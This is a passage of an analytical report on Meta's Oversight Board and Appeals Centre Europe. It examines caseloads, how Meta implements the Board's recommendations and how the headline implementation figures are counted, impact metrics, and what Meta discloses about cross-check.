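Unlike the Board, Appeals Centre Europe aims to decide every eligible dispute it receives. It is an independent body that settles disputes between social media platforms and users in the European Union. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, over half of them eligible. It had 9 times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025.

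By the end of August 2025, Appeals Centre Europe had issued far more decisions than the Board. Its *Transparency Report* (2025) counts more than 1,500 in the roughly ten months since it began taking disputes, and the average case took a few weeks. But the Centre has much less power over each post, because its decisions don't bind platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, while Meta has to follow the Board's.

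In the year to March 2026, the Appeals Centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content. Because the Centre doesn't pick out the hardest disputes, this figure is a better guide than the Board's overturn rate to how often users who complain are right. It doesn't measure the platforms' overall error rate, since users mostly dispute decisions they think are wrong.

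## What the reports say about Meta's responses

The Board reports that Meta almost always obeys its rulings and replies to its recommendations on time. Meta can choose whether to carry out the recommendations. By August 2025, the Board had verified that Meta had carried out about a third of them, at least in part.

### Rulings and replies

In its 2023 report, the Oversight Board said it had seen Meta carry out rulings within seven days and answer recommendations within 60. In its five-year retrospective, it said Meta had kept its promises to do both. Neither source gives the number of days Meta took. The 2023 and 2024 annual reports also do not give the number of identical posts Meta restored or removed after each ruling, though these posts could affect far more users than the original.

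The Oversight Board recorded one late reply from Meta in 2022, to its opinion on cross-check, the review system for high-profile users. Meta took 90 days to answer the opinion's 32 recommendations, which made up more than a third of that year's total.

The Oversight Board also grades the content of Meta's replies, because a prompt reply can still be a refusal. The Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* defines a "comprehensive" reply as one that addresses every part of the recommendation, gives a concrete timeline and commits Meta to action. A reply that does two of these is "somewhat comprehensive", and one that does fewer is "not comprehensive".

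The Board hasn't always applied this test strictly. It asked Meta for a public list of the people and organizations the company designates as dangerous, and Meta said it would take no further action. The Board still graded that reply "comprehensive" in a list dated January 2023.

### How the Board tracks recommendations

The Board separately tracks what Meta does after replying to a recommendation. The table below gives the number of recommendations in each of the Board's categories, with the category names shortened. All figures are running totals since January 2021.

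| Category | Meaning | 2022 report (April 2023) | 2023 report (May 2024) | 2024 report (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation demonstrated | Meta has given the Board enough data to verify it | 27 | 45 | 60 |
| Partial implementation demonstrated | The same, for a central part of the recommendation | 14 | 30 | 47 |
| Progress reported | Meta has committed to it but not finished | 84 | 81 | 89 |
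| Reported as done, or as existing work | Meta has not published enough evidence | 29 | 42 | 47 |
| Declined after feasibility assessment | Meta looked into it, then refused and explained why | 10 | 15 | 12 |
| Declined | Meta understood and considered it, but refused | 23, including the next row | 32 | 34 |
| Omitted or reframed | Meta misunderstood it | Included above | 16 | 26 |
| Awaiting first response | Meta has not yet replied | 4 | 5 | Not listed |
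| Sum of the rows | | 191 | 266 | 315 |
| Total the Board states | | 191 | 266 | 317 |

The Board doesn't explain why the two recommendations are missing from the 2024 table. They may have been awaiting a reply, since the table has no row for recommendations at that stage. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a running list of its replies, includes two dated 22 August 2025, four days after the Board's cut-off.

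The number of recommendations for which the Board had verified full or partial implementation rose from 41 to 75 and then 107, or from 21% of all recommendations to 28% and then 34%. The pace did not increase, as the Board verified a net 34 more in the 13 months between the first two tables and 32 more in the following 15 months. The share kept rising partly because the Board made fewer new recommendations, 51 in the later period compared with 75 in the earlier one. If it had made another 75, the latest share would have been 31%.

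When the Board calls a recommendation "verified", the evidence may have come from Meta rather than from the Board's own research. The category names refer to published information, but the definitions require only that Meta give the Board enough data. The Board also uses internal Meta data to assess impact. One early recommendation asked Meta to stop its automated systems from wrongly flagging posts about breast cancer symptoms. In January 2023 the Board listed it as something Meta said it had done but had not published proof of. The Board later listed it as fully demonstrated, probably because Meta had supplied figures by then.

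The Board also counts repeated requests separately. At least four of the recommendations it rated as partly implemented in January 2023 asked Meta to tell users which rule they had broken. The Board had made this request in decisions on four different posts, so a single change by Meta could add four to the total. Meta groups similar recommendations in its own progress updates.

Refusals and misunderstandings rose from 33 recommendations (17%) to 63 (24%), then to 72 (23%). In three decisions, for example, the Board asked Meta to translate its internal guidance for moderators into the languages they review. Meta refused each time, saying that its moderators are fluent in English. On the Board's recommendation, Meta had also commissioned the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to review its moderation during the May 2021 conflict in Israel and Palestine. The 2022 review found that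 weak language skills and cultural knowledge had led Meta to remove too much content in Palestinian Arabic and too little antisemitic content.

### The 74% and 75% headlines

In its 2024 report, the Oversight Board said that 74% of its 317 recommendations were "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". This measure is much broader than verified implementation, and also broader than the one the Board used for its first headline figure. When it published its 2021 report, the Board said that Meta had demonstrated implementation or reported progress on two-thirds of that year's 86 recommendations, a count that excluded work Meta said it was already doing.

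The three ways of counting give very different results from the same tables.

| What counts | 2022 report | 2023 report | 2024 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified implementation, full or partial | 21% | 28% | 34% |
| The above, plus progress reported | 65% | 59% | 62% |
| All of these, plus work reported as done or already existing | 81% | 74% | 77% |

Only verified implementation has risen steadily. The two broader measures were lower in the 2024 report than in the 2022 one, because much of the newly verified work had already counted as progress.

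The 2024 table also works out to 77% where the report's text has 74%. The previous year's table works out to 74%, so the Board may have reused an old figure, though the match could be a coincidence.

In its five-year retrospective of December 2025, the Board dropped the qualifications and wrote that Meta "has implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations. The Board was almost certainly using the broad definition without saying so. To reach 75% by verified implementation, Meta would have had to complete about 130 more recommendations in under four months, after adding only 32 in the previous 15 months. Social Media Today then repeated the 75% figure as evidence of the Board's value.

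Counting work in progress can be justified because some changes take years. In January 2021 the Board asked Meta to make Facebook's and Instagram's rules consistent with each other. Meta agreed but repeatedly postponed the work. The Board's 2024 report lists unified rules among the changes Meta made in 2024 or early 2025. But a commitment can remain unfinished indefinitely, and the annual tables don't show how long each recommendation has been in progress.

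### Meta's own count

Meta gave an even higher headline figure in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). It said it had committed to implementing, or to exploring the feasibility of implementing, 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. That is about 261 recommendations, including some that Meta may still reject.

The Board asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from its rule on hateful conduct. Meta replied on 20 June 2025 that it was assessing whether this was feasible, and its public list still showed that response in June 2026. Removing the word would take little work, so Meta has probably delayed more because it disagrees than because the change is technically difficult.

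Meta's categories are also looser than the Board's. The Board rates a recommendation as partly implemented only if Meta has carried out a central part of it. Meta uses "implementing in part" when it agrees with the overall aim and has done, or will do, work "related to the board's guidance". It marks a recommendation "complete" when it has done what it promised in its reply, which may be less than the Board asked for.

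The appendix to Meta's report for the second half of 2025 lists 89 entries, of which 21 are complete, 49 in progress and 17 long term. Meta will give no further updates on the other two. The appendix covers only these entries, so it doesn't show how many of the 326 recommendations Meta has finished.

Meta and the Board disagree about whether Meta implemented one of the Board's recommendations. After the breast cancer case, the Board asked Meta to let users appeal to a human reviewer whenever an automated system removed a post for adult nudity. The January 2023 list gives Meta's response as "Implemented fully" and the Board's assessment as "Recommendation declined after feasibility assessment". The Board kept that assessment in its later list, so the two organisations would count the recommendation differently in their figures.

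The Board and Meta may also disagree about a more recent recommendation, listed in the appendix, that researchers who had used CrowdTangle get access to its replacement within three weeks of applying. The Board said it would consider this done once Meta supplied a full list of former users and showed that at least 75% had waited no more than three weeks. Meta refused to share the list, citing privacy, but marked the recommendation complete because it had improved the application process. By its own test, the Board couldn't count that as full implementation, though it might accept it as partial.

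Meta marked as complete a request for figures on account restrictions by region and country. It relied mainly on reports it publishes under EU law, which cover only EU member states.

### Effects on users

Even a verified recommendation may have little effect, so the Board has also published figures on what changed for users. Meta says most impact assessments use its own internal data, while the Board carries out some independently. The figures generally show that a new feature was in use, but few show how much difference it made.

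The breast cancer recommendation produced one of the earliest figures. In the 30 days from 26 February 2023, improved detection on Instagram sent 2,500 more posts to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically. The Board conceded in its 2022 report that this figure was hard to interpret "without a denominator", since nobody outside Meta can tell whether 2,500 was most of the affected posts or a tiny share. The reviewers may also have removed some of the posts. The Board's 2023 report gives a total of 3,500 posts over two 30-day periods.

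Meta also began warning users when a post was very likely to break its rules. Over 12 weeks, it issued warnings about more than 100 million pieces of content, and users deleted their posts more than 20% of the time. That implies at least 20 million deletions, but without a comparison group of similar users who saw no warning, we can't tell how many of these the warnings caused. Some users may also have deleted posts that broke no rule, and the Board doesn't report how often the warnings were wrong.

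The Board may not have known whether these warnings continued. In a recommendation that Meta answered in February 2026, the Board asked for something comparable "if this intervention is no longer in effect". Its annual tables don't show whether Meta's changes are still in place.

Meta also puts labels on AI-made content. During a 29-day period in October 2024, Facebook users saw more than 360 million labelled items, and Instagram users saw 330 million. They clicked for more information on 6 million pieces on Facebook (about 2%) and 13 million on Instagram (about 4%). Users can read a label without clicking on it, so a low click rate doesn't necessarily mean the labels failed. The Board doesn't report how much AI-made content had no label, or whether the labels helped anyone recognise a fake.

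Meta had been removing posts that used "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", about people on its list of dangerous individuals. The word caused more removals than any other. The Board's own data team found that after Meta relaxed the rule, the number of daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. The team compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025, using 31,498 posts.

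This comparison can't separate the effect of the rule change from that of events in the news. Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah and Hamas in late September and October 2024, which would probably have increased the use of the word under any rule. A comparison with similar words that Meta had never restricted would help. The 50,000-view threshold also excludes most ordinary users' posts. The number of removals before and after the change would be more direct evidence, but the Board's report doesn't include it.

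A similar figure from Iran comes from a slightly better-designed comparison. Instagram posts with the protest slogan "marg bar Khamenei", literally "death to Khamenei", rose by 29% after Meta allowed the slogan during the protests. The count covered the same pages, groups and accounts before and after, so new accounts can't explain the rise, but the protests themselves could.

Since early 2025, users who break a less serious rule for the first time can avoid a strike by completing a short educational exercise. The Board said that over three months 7.1 million Facebook users and 730,000 Instagram users "opted to view" the notice offering this. Turner (2025), in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, gave the same figures for the number of users eligible to have a strike removed. Nearly 3 million users began the exercise. That is about 38% of those eligible if Turner is right, but the share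 could be much lower if the Board is right. At least 80% of those who began the exercise finished it. Neither source says how many went on to break the rules again.

The figures on Meta's "trusted partners", outside groups that report harmful content, are more informative because they have a baseline and a denominator. Meta resolved 69% of these groups' reports within five days in the second quarter of 2022 and 81% two years later, while the amount of content the partners sent quadrupled. The figures measure speed, which the Board had asked Meta to improve, rather than accuracy.

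### What Meta tells the Board

The Board depends on Meta for much of its evidence. According to its special report on cross-check, an extra layer of review, Facebook asked the Board for advice on penalties for political leaders when it referred Donald Trump's suspension, but did not mention that cross-check covered many of them. Facebook disclosed cross-check only after the Board asked whether Trump's account had gone through the ordinary process.

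The Oversight Board asked Facebook to publish error rates for its cross-check programme. Facebook declined, partly because the system covered only a "small number of decisions". The Wall Street Journal later reported that at least 5.8 million users had been in the programme in 2020. Facebook told the Board that it completed fewer than 10,000 cross-check reviews a day, a small number compared with its millions of daily decisions, but admitted that its wording could mislead.

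Special treatment could affect whether a post stayed up. Al Jazeera's page, which had cross-check protection, could post a news report about a dangerous organization under an exception for reporting. Facebook removed the same report when a user without that protection shared it, although its rules had a similar exception for neutral discussion.

Meta has since revised how it chooses and monitors the users in its cross-check programme. It also reported that review times for 90% of the tasks in the queue fell by 96% between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023. That percentage alone doesn't show how long reviews now take, and a harmful post could still stay online for hours or days.

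The Board's figures on Meta's answers to its questions look better. Meta fully answered 86% of the questions in both 2021 and 2022. It left 19 of 313 unanswered in 2021 (6%) and 13 of 356 in 2022 (4%). The improvement seems to have come during 2021. Fourteen of that year's 19 unanswered questions concerned decisions published by the end of June. For decisions published in the second half, Meta left five of 157 questions unanswered (3%).

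These percentages would not have revealed the problem with cross-check, because Facebook did answer the question about Trump's account and the Board had never directly asked how large the programme was. After the dispute, Facebook promised to volunteer relevant background in future cases. The Board said it would report on whether Facebook did so, but its annual reports for 2023 and 2024 contain no such assessment.

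The Board also waited a long time for access to data through CrowdTangle, which it wanted partly to measure the effect of its recommendations. It got access only after appealing to Meta's leadership. Meta later hired a data scientist to help confirm that it had carried out recommendations. In 2022 some decisions also took longer because the Board had to negotiate with Meta over how much confidential information it could publish. The Board missed its 90-day target for most decisions that year, though translation and its own scheduling also contributed.

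In the five-year retrospective, the Board admitted to "frustrations" and said it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". Dawn reported this under the headline *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. The retrospective says the Board still lacks, for example, regular data on how accurately Meta enforces its rule on violence and incitement. The Board asked Meta to publish this data after Meta wrongly removed posts about abortion. Meta has not provided it, so the Board can't tell whether those removals were isolated mistakes or part of a wider problem.
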